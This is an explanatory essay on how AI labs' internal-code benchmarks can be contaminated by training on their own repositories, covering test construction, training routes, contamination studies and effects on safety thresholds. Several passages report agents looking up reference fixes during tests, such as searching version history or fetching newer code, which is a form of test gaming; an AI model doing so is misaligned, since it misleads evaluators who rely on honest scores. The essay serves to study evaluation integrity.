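# Contamination risk when AI labs train models on their own codebases

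## How AI labs test models on their own past code changes

Before releasing a large AI model, the company that built it usually tests how well the model can do AI research. One way is to give the model a task that the company's engineers have already finished, such as fixing a bug in the software that runs their experiments. These tasks are realistic, and the lab knows they can be solved and can check the model's attempt against the engineers' solution.

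The method's weakness is that the lab has the finished solution in its own files and also chooses what goes into the model's training data. If that data included the solution, or text describing it, the model may reproduce the answer from memory, and the score would no longer measure the skill being tested. Researchers call this contamination, which means exposure in training to information about a test task's solution that the model must lack for the test to be valid. Public benchmarks have long had this problem because their questions and answers circulate on the web. Web crawlers do not normally collect a lab's internal code, which is private, but the lab that trains the model already has a copy.

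### A code change, from draft to merge

Software teams keep their code in a repository, which stores the current files and the full history of changes to them. Some companies keep most of their code in one very large repository, called a monorepo. To change the code, an engineer opens a branch, a parallel version in which edits affect nobody else, and then submits a pull request, a proposal to add those edits to the main code. Colleagues review the proposal and often ask for revisions. Once they are satisfied, someone merges it. Besides the final code, this process leaves a record of early drafts, review comments and a description of the problem. When a lab later builds a test from such a change, the merged version is called the reference change.

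In a hypothetical case, a lab's repository contains a data loader, a program that reads training examples from disk and passes them to a model in batches. When a training run stops and restarts, a bug makes the loader reshuffle the examples and start from the beginning of the new order, so the model gets some examples twice and misses others. An engineer drafts a fix on a branch on 10 March, and the team merges it on 20 March. Months later, the lab turns the fix into a test item to find out whether its newest model could have written it.

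### Building one test item

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety and capability tests, describes a test called Monorepo-Bench. Testers set a working copy of the code back to a branch from before the change and give the agent, a model that can run commands and edit files, a prompt describing what needs changing. The agent then modifies the files with command-line tools and Python. The attempt succeeds only if the result passes all the hidden unit tests for that task, which are small programs that check the code's behaviour. People write the prompts, the tests and any hints.

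For the data loader, the lab would restore the code as it stood before the fix and tell the agent that restarted runs repeat some examples. The hidden test might start a short run, interrupt it halfway, resume it and count how often each example came up.

Hidden tests usually come in two kinds. Some fail on the old code and pass once the fix is correct. Others are regression tests, which pass both before and after a correct fix and catch an agent that breaks other parts of the code while fixing the problem. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes both kinds in a public benchmark of the same design.

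Restoring a repository's old code for a test can leave the later fix in its version history. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that agents with unrestricted command-line access could search that history for the fix or fetch the patched code over the network. The Center therefore moved the real history to a hidden location, gave the agent a fresh repository with a single initial commit, and restored the original history only for grading. This stops an agent from looking up the answer during the test, but no change to the test environment can remove an answer the model absorbed in training.

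Hidden tests cannot distinguish a fix that the model remembered from one it worked out, because they check only what the code does. Remembering the fix may even help a model pass. OpenAI found that some tests in SWE-bench Verified were so specific that they could reject correct solutions, and a model that remembers the original fix is more likely to match the details those tests require.

### Training stages and their dates

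Whether a model could have been trained on the data-loader fix depends on the stage of training and how recent that stage's data is. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection, much of it from the web. Continued pretraining applies the same kind of learning to a smaller, more deliberately chosen collection, which might be recent documents or code. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Coding tasks suit reinforcement learning well because hidden tests can do the scoring, and a lab can make these tasks from repositories in much the same way as it makes test items.

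Each stage has its own training cutoff, the latest date of its data, so one model can have several cutoffs. In the hypothetical case, the lab trained its model on web data, a snapshot of the repository (a copy from a single day), and agent logs, which record AI agents' sessions, including the code the agents read and wrote.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 January | The model's web data end |
| 10 March | An engineer drafts the fix on a branch |
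| 15 March | The lab copies the repository for training |
| 20 March | The team merges the fix |
| 30 April | The agent logs end |

If the lab quoted only the January date, the fix would look seven weeks too recent to be in the model's training data. But the snapshot was taken between the draft and the merge, so it contains the fix only if it included unmerged branches. The logs continue for almost six weeks after the merge, and any agent that opened the data loader in that time could have left the repaired code in its log, whatever its task.

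### OpenAI's internal tests

OpenAI has used tests of this kind for several generations of models. In the December 2025 card for its coding model GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI reported a test called OpenAI PRs, with tasks taken directly from its employees' internal pull requests. OpenAI said it wanted to measure if and when models could automate the job of an OpenAI research engineer. Monorepo-Bench, in the March and April 2026 cards, follows the same steps, but OpenAI describes the tasks a little less precisely, as replicating "pull-request style contributions" in a large internal repository. These are probably still real past changes. If some of the tasks were instead written for the test and never merged, the repository's history would contain no reference change for them, and the risk from training on that history would be much smaller.

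GPT-5.4 Thinking passed 59.33% of Monorepo-Bench, and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini 54.00%.

A second test, OpenAI-Proof Q&A, consists of 20 research and engineering problems that each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day, such as an unexplained drop in performance or a subtle bug. The model gets the code and the records of the affected runs and must explain the cause. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 4.16%, less than one problem in 20, and the mini model scored 7.5%. That difference means little when each problem is worth five points. The low scores are weak evidence against contamination, at least for models of that generation. A model that had memorised the lab's own write-ups of these problems should have solved more than one, but a model can train on a text and still fail to recall it when asked.

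OpenAI dropped both tests in its July *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). It wrote that Monorepo-Bench was becoming saturated, meaning that scores were getting too close to the maximum to tell models apart, and that some OpenAI-Proof Q&A problems had turned out to be unsolvable under test conditions. It also wanted more realistic, end-to-end tasks. It did not give contamination as a reason. The saturation claim is slightly puzzling because GPT-5.4 Thinking scored about 59% in March and OpenAI placed GPT-5.5 only slightly higher in April. Either GPT-5.6 scored much higher, or the highest achievable score was well below 100%, as it would be if some of the benchmark's tests were faulty.

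The Internal Research Debugging Evaluation, the successor test for work on internal code, measures whether models can debug 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments. Each bug took experienced researchers hours to days to resolve. The evaluation also includes six auditing tasks, in which the model must rediscover misaligned behaviour or a faulty training environment from a real experiment without hints. OpenAI ran it alongside the two older tests in April, when GPT-5.5 reached a median of 50.5%, no significant improvement on GPT-5.4 Thinking. The GPT-5.6 models did meaningfully better in July. In September, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, which matches 32 out of 41.

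OpenAI attributes the rise to a better ability to search large codebases, inspect experiments and identify likely causes of failure, which probably explains much of it. Astra also beat its predecessor on NanoGPT, which scores an agent on how much time it saves in training a small language model, so the improvement was not confined to old internal bugs. But OpenAI gave the same count and description of the bugs in April, July and September, which suggests that the set is fixed. Each new model tends to have later training data than the last, so there are more chances for that data to include the solutions. With 41 bugs, four remembered solutions would account for almost ten percentage points.

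The answers may also be easier for a model to pick up in training than a code change is. In April, OpenAI did a rough analysis of how success varied with the time a bug had originally taken to solve. It counted any help that would unblock the user as a success, including a partial explanation of the cause. A model that had never seen the corrected code could meet that standard if it had trained on a colleague's message that identified the cause.

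### The decision that the scores inform

These results feed into OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking capabilities that could cause severe harm and deciding which safeguards a model needs. In the March card, OpenAI defined the High threshold for AI self-improvement, one of the framework's categories, as equivalent to "a performant mid-career research engineer". It judged GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.5, the GPT-5.6 models and GPT-6 Astra to be below that threshold.

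That changed in November. In its newest system card, OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement and its companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, as below High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on the evaluations behind the High rating.

Contamination matters more under the new rating. Remembered answers raise scores, so contamination could not have caused the low scores that OpenAI cited in March and April to rule out High capability. Once a high score counts as evidence that a model has crossed the threshold, contamination can cause a false alarm. A false alarm is the less serious mistake, since it leads to safeguards that the model did not need. It is more worrying if a lab knows its internal code may have been in training but cannot tell how much that helped, because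 the lab then has a ready reason to discount a high score that may reflect real capability.

### What OpenAI discloses about the tested code

OpenAI discusses contamination in its cards, but mostly for other subjects. In the September card, it warned that exposure to historical vulnerabilities might have inflated Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of attacks on a web browser's JavaScript engine. In one case it described, Astra received the description and patch of one flaw, failed to build a working attack from it, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from vulnerabilities disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. For one of its biology tests, OpenAI said the question set is uncontaminated because it and a partner wrote the set in-house and it "has not been published".

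Secrecy of that kind protects fairly well against contamination from web data, but poorly against contamination from internal code, because the organisation that keeps the code secret also assembles the training set. A research repository is also harder to lock away than an unpublished quiz written only for testing, since hundreds of people and agents may read and copy it every day in their work.

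In its descriptions of these tests, OpenAI does not state whether the tested model's training data included the repository, the fixes or the discussions around them. The March card covers the procedure and grading for Monorepo-Bench, and the April to September accounts of the debugging evaluation cover the number of bugs, the time they took to fix and the results. OpenAI may well have checked for this overlap without publishing the answer.

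The general statements about training data also leave this unclear. In the March and July cards, OpenAI listed public internet data, data from third parties, and "information that our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". The last phrase would cover code written by OpenAI's researchers, though it is perhaps more naturally read as referring to example answers they write specially for training. In the September card's section on training data, OpenAI omitted the list and wrote only that it had trained Astra on "diverse datasets" and filtered them.

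## What counts as contamination, and what is familiarity with a codebase

Even if OpenAI disclosed that a tested model had trained on its internal repository, outsiders would still need to know what the model saw there. Code from before a bug fix teaches a model roughly what a new engineer learns in the first months of the job, while the merged fix gives it the answer to a test task based on that bug. Several kinds of exposure fall in between, and researchers disagree about which count as contamination.

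### Where researchers draw the line

*A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the field has no unified definition of contamination. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley, 2024) formally defines it as any leakage of information that gives a signal for the correct answer to at least one test item. Under this definition, a paraphrase counts, and so does a different correct answer to the same question. The definition excludes general knowledge of language, practice at the same type of task on other material, and exposure to test questions without the answers, although all of these can raise scores.

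Other researchers are stricter and count exposure to test questions without their answers as contamination. *Benchmark Data Contamination of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, lists it as one of four levels, below full exposure with answers. For tests on a lab's own code, the disagreement is about whether training on the repository as it stood before the change counts as contamination. That code is part of the question, since the agent receives it at the start of the test and has to repair it.

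For these tests, exposure is contamination only if it reveals something about the solution. Familiarity is knowledge of a codebase's structure and conventions that does not include the solution. It can also make a score misleading, but only for some purposes.

### Kinds of exposure, from most to least revealing

Suppose the fix to the data loader makes each training run save, along with its progress, the random seed that set the order of the examples and the loader's position in that order. A restarted run can then continue where it stopped. A model's training data could have included this solution, or something close to it, in several forms.

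The reference change reveals the most, because the pull request contains a description of the problem and the exact lines that the engineer removed and added. The model therefore sees the task and its solution together, which seems to matter. *Rethinking the effects of data contamination in Code Intelligence* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested two older models, LLaMA and StarCoder, on items built from their public training data and on altered versions that they had not seen. When the training data had contained task and solution together, the models' answers scored 13.41% higher on one measure of similarity to the reference answer and 7.39% higher on another. The paper found no significant effect when the data had contained only the task, only the solution, or both in separate places. Today's models are larger and probably remember more, so I would not rely on those null results for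 them.

A snapshot from after the merge contains the repaired data loader but no sign that it was ever broken, so the model has to connect the repaired file with the bug report by itself. This is probably easier in a repair test than in the experiments by Yang and colleagues, because the agent also gets the old file, which has the same name and mostly the same lines.

Discussion of the fix may contain no code. For example, an engineer might have written in a chat that restarted runs lose their place because nobody saves the seed. Training on this message would give a model the cause and most of the fix. *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026), a study of questions about software repositories, found that models repeated some accepted answers from the programming forum Stack Overflow almost word for word, and that their accuracy fell substantially when the researchers told them to ignore prior knowledge.

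A near-duplicate contains the same solution in different words or code. For example, another team may have copied the data loader and repaired its copy, a public library may have had the same bug, or an earlier model may have written its own version of the fix. Such reuse is common enough to affect tests that use only new repositories. *BenchChecker* (2026) tested three models on 580 repositories newer than the models' reported training cutoffs and found strong signs of memorisation for about 15% of the repositories. One of these was a collection of Java teaching projects, and a project with the same name and similar content had been on GitHub since 2018.

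Other tasks from the same test set reveal less. Practising on the lab's fix for a crash in saving checkpoints does not show the model the data-loader fix, but it may teach the model how the lab words its prompts, what the hidden tests tend to check and where the code for saving progress is.

The repository before the change reveals the least. A model trained on it has seen the buggy data loader and the surrounding code, which counts as familiarity unless an engineer had already left a comment in the file explaining the bug.

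Models often remember much less than they have seen. *SWE Atlas* (2026) includes tasks that require reorganising code, with reference changes available in public version histories. It found that even passing solutions shared little text with those changes. *E2E-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents rebuild public software from a specification, measured what share of the 12-token sequences in an agent's code also occurred in the original (a token is a word or part of one). The share was above half on 24 to 30 of 186 tasks for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Eight other models had no task above half, though their developers probably also had access to much of the same public code.

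In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what four models could recall about SWE-bench Verified, a public set of past bug fixes. They revealed each bug report piece by piece, without the code, and human experts checked the replies for details that the prompt had not supplied. Every model produced such details on more than 65% of the tasks and recalled part of the patch or its tests on more than 18%. The 65% includes replies that only named the right file or function, which a model might guess if it knew the software well. Recall of the patch or its tests is hard to explain unless the model had been exposed to the fix.

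### Near-duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

Near-duplicates are hard to find because they may share almost no text with the test item. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for them in Olmo 3's public training data. They counted a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item. Such duplicates include harder or more general problems that contain the tested one.

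The researchers searched a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all the data from later training, about 260 gigabytes of text. They used an embedding model to turn each training and test item into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content got similar numbers. For every test item, they kept the closest 0.1% of matches in each dataset and took 100 of them, either the closest or a random sample. They then used Gemini 3 Flash to classify each pair as a true duplicate or not, and the stronger Gemini 3 Pro to check the pairs Flash had flagged.

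Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one near-duplicate in the training data, as did 75.9% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems. For example, one MBPP exercise is to flatten a nested list, and the training data contained a differently written function that does the same thing. No single ordinary text-overlap filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

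Spiesberger and colleagues describe these figures as lower bounds because they searched only part of the pretraining data and the judge missed some duplicates. Compared with their own labels, the judge missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which the test problem was part of a larger training problem. But it also wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of non-duplicates. One flagged match out of 100 is enough for a problem to count, so even a small error rate can inflate the figures. The second check should have removed many of these errors, but I would still treat 76% as an estimate, not a minimum.

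To measure the effect on scores, the researchers split each of three benchmarks in half, trained Olmo 3 further on copies or near-duplicates of one half, and tested it on both halves. They also tested it on a related benchmark to see whether it had learned anything more general. They used only the murder mysteries from MuSR, a set of reasoning problems based on long stories. ZebraLogic consists of logic puzzles.

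| Benchmark | Extra training | Seen half | Unseen half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR | Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR | Near-duplicates | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% | 28.3–29.8% |
| MBPP | None | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP | Near-duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| ZebraLogic | None | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
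| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic | Near-duplicates | 28.0–39.2% | 28.4–36.8% | 49.3–50.7% |

On MuSR, training on half the mysteries helped just as much with the other half. Training on items that were similar but not duplicates made little difference to MuSR or MBPP, so a shared topic does not explain the gains. On ZebraLogic, training on near-duplicates hardly helped, and one version lowered scores. The ZebraLogic results are hard to interpret because Olmo 3's original training data already contained exact copies of about half the puzzles.

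The researchers use "shallow generalisation" to describe gains that extend to a benchmark's unseen items but not to related benchmarks. Their evidence that the gains don't extend to related benchmarks is weaker than their evidence for the gains themselves. The related benchmark for MuSR was so hard that Olmo 3 scored only slightly above random guessing, and the one for ZebraLogic consists of science questions. The coding benchmark MBPP had a better match in HumanEval, where near-duplicates raised the score by almost 12 percentage points. For code, then, the model seems to have learned something it could use beyond MBPP.

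A separate experiment aimed for a more realistic amount of duplication. From the MBPP search, the researchers estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item. They then trained Olmo 3 and two Qwen models on 10,000 examples that included four near-duplicates of each of 125 MuSR mysteries. After ten passes through the data, the models scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen mysteries, and 13 to 17 points higher on seen ones, than models trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of the gap on unseen mysteries came from the clean model getting worse during training. The duplication was also still partly artificial, because the search had found no near-duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data, while the experiment put duplicates of all 125 mysteries into one small training set.

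These were models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the ones labs test on internal code. Spiesberger and colleagues also warn against reading the results as debunking AI progress. But the MuSR result suggests that if a lab trains on half of its past changes and tests on the rest, the held-out half may not be a clean comparison, especially if the tasks share a format.

### How much familiarity helps

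*SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) tried to familiarize a model with a codebase without giving it the test answers. The researchers had a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, work on made-up tasks in Django, a web framework, and trained a smaller model on records of those sessions. After training on 8,000 sessions, the smaller model solved 52.2% of the Django tasks in SWE-bench Verified, against 51.2% for the larger one. When trained on general coding data instead, it did not match the larger model even after 16,000 sessions. The method also worked on SymPy, a mathematics library, but on Sphinx, a documentation tool, the smaller model solved 37.1% of the tasks against the larger model's 43.5%.

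Shen and colleagues write that the sessions contained no information about the test issues or their solutions, but this may not be quite true. They took the code from five points spread across the period of the test issues, so the later copies probably included fixes for some of the earlier issues. The gain may come partly from familiarity with the codebase and partly from exposure to these later copies.

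Chen and colleagues tried to remove familiarity by disguising the SWE-bench Verified repositories. They renamed files and functions, reordered code and rewrote some of it without changing its behavior. Django's QuerySet, for instance, could become LedgerSuite. Pass rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, and renaming had the largest effect of any single change. In one Django task, the agent took 217 actions instead of 37 to produce the same patch, mostly because it had to search for code it would otherwise have found immediately.

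The disguise did not seem to make the tasks themselves harder. GPT-5.4-mini solved 19 of the 110 tasks newer than the model (17.27%) with or without it, although 19 is too few to rule out a small effect. The drop on the older tasks does not measure familiarity alone, because renaming everything also makes it harder for a model to recall the specific fix. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite had the largest drop, but the researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage.

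### The argument that engineers know the codebase too

A lab could reasonably defend training on its own repository, because the test is supposed to measure how well a model could do a research engineer's job at that lab. Engineers there know the code and have read many past changes, so a fair comparison lets the model prepare too, which it does by training. By this argument, training on the repository gives the model no unfair advantage, and its score needs no correction.

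*Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) describes what an experienced contributor knows: which test file to run for part of a system, which module to check for a certain type of bug, and which fixes to avoid because they have broken other code before. This knowledge doesn't include the solution to a bug that nobody has fixed.

The argument is wrong to treat training on the repository as the same kind of preparation. A model trained on an April snapshot may know how to repair the data loader, which no engineer at the lab knew on 9 March, the day before the first draft. To test whether its engineers could find the fix, the lab would not ask the colleague who had reviewed it. The argument does support training on a snapshot of the repository from before any text revealing the tested fixes existed.

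Whether familiarity with the codebase is a fair advantage depends on the purpose of the test. If the lab wants to know how much the model would help it now, familiarity should count, because the model's future tasks will be in the same codebase. Those tasks will all be newer than the model's last training snapshot, so a realistic test also uses tasks newer than that snapshot.

A lab may instead want to know how well the model works on unfamiliar code. That matters if another company will use the model, if someone might steal it, or if the lab plans to start a new project from scratch. In those cases, training on the old repository makes the score too high even if the training data contains none of the tested fixes. OpenAI's High threshold compares a model with "a performant mid-career research engineer", which could mean someone who has worked on the lab's codebase for years or someone new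 to it.

| What the model trained on | Score as a measure of help to this lab now | Score as a measure of ability on unfamiliar code |
|---|---|---|
| The reference change or a later snapshot | Too high | Too high |
| Discussion that reveals the cause or remedy | Too high | Too high |
| A near-duplicate | Too high if it derives from the fix, fair if it is older than the task | Too high if unfamiliar code has fewer such precedents |
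| Other tasks from the test set | Mostly fair if they are older than the tested task | Probably too high |
| The repository before the change | Fair | Probably too high |

Training on an older public fix for the same bug is fair when the lab wants to measure how useful the model is now, because engineers could also have learned from the fix and many future tasks will have similar precedents.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, wrote that Grok 4.5 had an "advantage" on Cursor's own test, CursorBench, because an earlier snapshot of Cursor's codebase was in the training data, and it left the score out of its announcement.

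A lab can also give a model some familiarity without training it on the repository. Many teams already keep context files, such as AGENTS.md, that describe conventions, tests and debugging methods for coding agents. The lab can check such a file for answers before the test much more easily than it can check a training set.

### Looking up answers and choosing the best version

A model that never saw the fix in training may still find it during the test. CAISI, the AI testing centre at the US standards agency NIST, calls this solution contamination and distinguishes it from contamination of training data. In its runs of SWE-bench Verified, agents had internet access to install software. On two of 498 tasks, OpenAI's o3 used that access to read a newer version of the code it was supposed to repair. Using only tasks newer than the model does not prevent such lookups. But evaluators can find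 them in the record of the agent's session, which usually doesn't reveal recall from training.

Choosing a model version by its test score causes a different error, which can occur even if no version has seen any of the tasks. During training, a lab may save many versions of a model, run the same test on several and release the one that scores highest. Suppose ten versions each have a 50% chance of solving each of 41 tasks. The best of the ten would score about 62% on average through luck alone, but its expected score on a fresh set of equally hard tasks would be 50%. A lab can avoid this error by choosing the version on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another.

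### How much contamination adds to a score

The effect of contamination depends on the share of tasks the model has seen and on how much better it does on them. If c is the share of tasks seen, s the pass rate on unseen tasks and m the pass rate on seen ones, then

observed score = (1 − c)s + cm.

Suppose the model has seen a fifth of the tasks, and passes 55% of the unseen ones and 95% of the seen ones. Its observed score is 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.63. Without exposure it would have scored 0.55, so contamination added c(m − s) = 0.08, or eight percentage points.

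This calculation assumes that the seen and unseen tasks are equally difficult. If the seen tasks were easier, and the model would have passed 75% of them without having seen them, the clean score would have been 0.59 and contamination would have added only four points. If they were harder, and it would have passed only 35%, the clean score would have been 0.51 and contamination would have added twelve points. In the Olmo 3 study, easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have near-duplicates, so a simple comparison of seen and unseen tasks may often exaggerate the effect of contamination.

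The calculation also assumes that exposure to some tasks does not help with the others, which was false in the MuSR experiment. After training on exact copies of half the mysteries, Olmo 3 passed 87.9% of the seen half and 87.3% of the unseen half. With c at 0.5, the formula gives an excess of only 0.3 points, even though the training had raised the score on unseen mysteries by 21 points.

A safety decision is difficult here because the lab sees 0.63 but may not know c. Suppose the lab has decided to add safeguards at a clean score of 0.60, and the model passes 95% of the tasks it has seen.

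| Share of tasks seen | Clean score implied by an observed 0.63 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.63 |
| 5% | 0.61 |
| 10% | 0.59 |
| 20% | 0.55 |
| 40% | 0.42 |

The decision changes once the model has seen about 9% of the tasks, or four out of 41, so even a low guess at contamination could justify leaving out the safeguards. Because a false alarm is the less harmful mistake, the lab should act on the uncorrected score until it has measured how many tasks the model saw.

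An inflated score is more dangerous when the lab relies on the tested skill for safety. For example, a lab might use high scores on auditing tasks like those in OpenAI's debugging evaluation to justify letting a model audit its experiments. If the model had remembered the answers, it would look like a better auditor than it is, and the lab might not find out until the model missed a new problem.

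## How a lab's own code gets into training data

OpenAI does not disclose whether its models train on the repository it tests them with, but Google, Meta and GitHub have published accounts of training models on their own code or their employees' work. Merged code is only one of the sources they describe. A bug fix can also reach a model through a reviewer's comment, a recording of an engineer's activity in a code editor or a design document.

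The table lists six routes. A route counts as documented if a company has described using it on its own data, and as plausible if it would follow from known practice but lacks a first-hand account.

| Route | Usual training stage | Does the solution come with it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on internal code to help staff | Continued pretraining, then fine-tuning | Yes, often together with the problem | Documented at Google and Meta |
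| Logs of employees' coding sessions | Continued pretraining or fine-tuning | Yes, if someone wrote or opened the fix | Documented at Google and Microsoft for coding assistants, plausible for full agent logs |
| Tasks built from merged pull requests | Reinforcement learning | Not directly, but training rewards finding it | Plausible |
| Documents, chat and incident reports | Continued pretraining | Often, in words | Documented at Google for documents, plausible for chat and incident reports |
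| Code later published or copied | Pretraining | Yes, usually without the bug report | Plausible |
| Logs of earlier test runs | Any stage that uses agent logs | Yes, if an attempt succeeded | Plausible |

### Training on internal code to help staff

*Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (Kini, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google trained a version of its Gemini model for its own engineers on about a trillion tokens of internal data. The data come from Google's monorepo, which has billions of lines of code, and from the tools around it. They include merged changes with their descriptions, reviewers' comments with the edits that resolved them, and bugs with their fixes. In the paper's illustrative mix, these kinds of data make up about two-fifths of the total, so a large part of the training pairs a problem or request with its solution.

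Most of the data enters during mid-training, a form of continued pretraining that starts before ordinary pretraining has finished. Google first tried adding it after pretraining, but the resulting model scored 11.9% on a set of data science tasks, compared with 45.8% for ordinary Gemini. Starting earlier and mixing in some of Gemini's original data raised the score to 39.0%. The remaining gap gives a lab some reason to keep internal code out of the models it sells.

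In September 2025, Google compared the customised model with ordinary Gemini on live work. It randomly assigned 29,000 developers one of the two models for seven working days without telling them which they had. The customised model needed 23% fewer rounds of conversation per request, and the code that developers accepted from it was 17% more likely to survive into the final submission. The developers were doing new work, so the model could not recall the finished changes, and most of these gains probably reflect familiarity with Google's code.

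In relative terms, the customised model scored 4% and 5% higher than ordinary Gemini on two internal benchmarks, and 5% higher on the public SWE-bench Verified. If it had been recalling many old Google fixes, its lead should have been larger on the internal benchmarks than on the public one, although the benchmarks may differ in how much room they leave for improvement.

Google held back some examples from each internal fine-tuning dataset for evaluation, but these examples could still overlap with the mid-training data. That data included merged code changes, and a held-back example might come from an editing session whose result an engineer later merged.

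*AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (Murali, Maddila and colleagues, 2023) describes CodeCompose, a Meta tool that suggests code as engineers type. Meta trained it on files that engineers had changed in the previous two years and kept only the latest version of each file, to avoid teaching the model bugs that engineers had since fixed. This is sensible for a coding assistant, but it puts the repaired code in the training data. If Meta had later built a test from those repairs, the training data would already have contained many of the answers.

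Meta tested CodeCompose by hiding lines in files it had kept out of training. The tool reproduced the hidden line exactly 40% to 58% of the time, depending on the programming language, or 1.4 to 4.1 times as often as a model trained only on public data. Meta separated training and test files by file path, which prevents the same file from appearing in both sets but would not catch code copied into another file. Meta later switched to the larger CodeLlama-7B, which it also fine-tuned on internal data, according to *Multi-line AI-assisted Code Authoring* (2024).

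A lab can limit this kind of contamination by keeping customised models separate from the ones it releases. Android Authority's *Skeptical of AI-coded software?* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, says Google plans more coding models for internal use and reportedly cannot release models trained on its private code. A lab avoids this kind of contamination if it tests only a public model without such training. But the model that helps with the lab's own research matters most for AI self-improvement, and it is also the most likely to have been trained on the repository. Some released models have been trained on private code too, including Grok 4.5, which was trained on a snapshot of Cursor's codebase.

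### How a merged pull request becomes a training example

A raw pull request is a poor training text. Its description may refer to a bug only by number, and the change itself is a list of added and removed lines with little of the surrounding code. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*, describe a pipeline called Clean-PR that converts public pull requests into complete examples. They illustrate it with a function that crashes when a model processes a single text instead of a batch. The pipeline works as follows:

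1. It discards pull requests that nobody merged, that bots created or that changed no relevant source code. After all its checks, about 3.05 million of 16.4 million remain.
2. It looks for a linked bug report. In the example, the engineer wrote that the change fixes the error in report 4288, so the pipeline adds the text of that report.
3. It applies the merged change to the old files to reconstruct the new ones.
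4. It rewrites the change as search-and-replace edits. Each edit quotes just enough old code to identify one place in the file and then gives the replacement.
5. It applies these edits to the old files and discards the pull request unless the result matches the new files exactly.
6. It joins the repository name, title, description, old code, edits and review comments into one text.

Applied to the hypothetical data-loader fix, the same steps would produce an example very close to the lab's test item.

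| Part of the training example | Content for the data-loader fix | Part of the test item? |
|---|---|---|
| Description and bug report | Restarted runs repeat some examples and miss others | Yes, as the prompt |
| Old code | The data loader before the fix | Yes |
| Edits | New lines that save the random seed and the loader's position | No, the agent has to write these |
| Review comments | A colleague asks whether the position is still right after a change in batch size | No |

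This puts the task and the solution together, the only kind of exposure that significantly raised scores in the experiments by Yang and colleagues. It also shows the model which files to change, because the example includes only those the engineer modified. Finding the right files is a large part of the agent's work in a test. Zhu and colleagues note that repositories in SWE-bench contain about 3,000 files on average, while a typical fix changes one or two.

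*daVinci-Dev* (2026) uses two formats for a similar purpose. One keeps the line-by-line changes, with comments and reviews in chronological order. The other, for Python projects, uses search-and-replace edits and adds a summary written by another model. In an example from the web server Waitress, the summary explains that the code wrongly strips certain characters from header values, and the edit deletes the code that strips them. In a test such as OpenAI's debugging evaluation, a summary like this could be the whole answer. The Python format also keeps the successive commits, the saved steps of the engineer's work, so earlier attempts can enter training along with the finished fix.

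Google's format for code edits resembles the test even more closely. The model receives the old code and an instruction, such as the description of a merged change, and must predict the edit. Only the changed tokens count towards the training loss, so the model is trained specifically to produce the answer.

Models learn something more general from these examples than how to make individual fixes. Zhu and colleagues trained a model on Clean-PR data and then fine-tuned it, and it solved 12.3 percentage points more of SWE-bench Verified than their baseline. Training on pull requests in the *daVinci-Dev* formats raised a 72-billion-parameter model's score from 38.0% to 46.4% when followed by a small fine-tuning set, and from 56.6% to 58.2% when followed by a stronger one. Both projects excluded the benchmark's repositories from training, so direct exposure to them cannot explain the gains. A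 lab has good reason to expect similar benefits from its own pull requests.

### Logs of employees' coding sessions

A lab's code can still enter training data when the lab leaves its repository out, because engineers send parts of the code to AI models whenever they use a coding assistant. In a March 2026 policy update for its assistant Copilot, GitHub, which Microsoft owns, said that over the past year it had started training on Microsoft employees' interactions with Copilot, and that it planned to add its own employees' interactions. GitHub reported that users accepted more of the model's suggestions in several programming languages, but gave no figures.

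Under its policy for individual customers, GitHub does not train on private repositories "at rest", meaning the stored files. But when a customer uses Copilot on a private repository, the code that Copilot processes may enter training unless the customer opts out. A lab with the same rule for its staff could train on whatever parts of its repository its engineers had open and still truthfully say that it does not train on the stored repository.

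Google's editor logs can capture a fix before anyone proposes it for review. The editor records a session as a series of snapshots. Google looks for a snapshot where the code failed to build and a later one where it built, and uses the difference between them as a training example. It can extract millions of examples this way without manual labelling. The training data also include fixes for failing tests. If the engineer in the hypothetical case had written a failing test for the data loader, logs like these could have captured the fix on 10 March, ten days before the merge.

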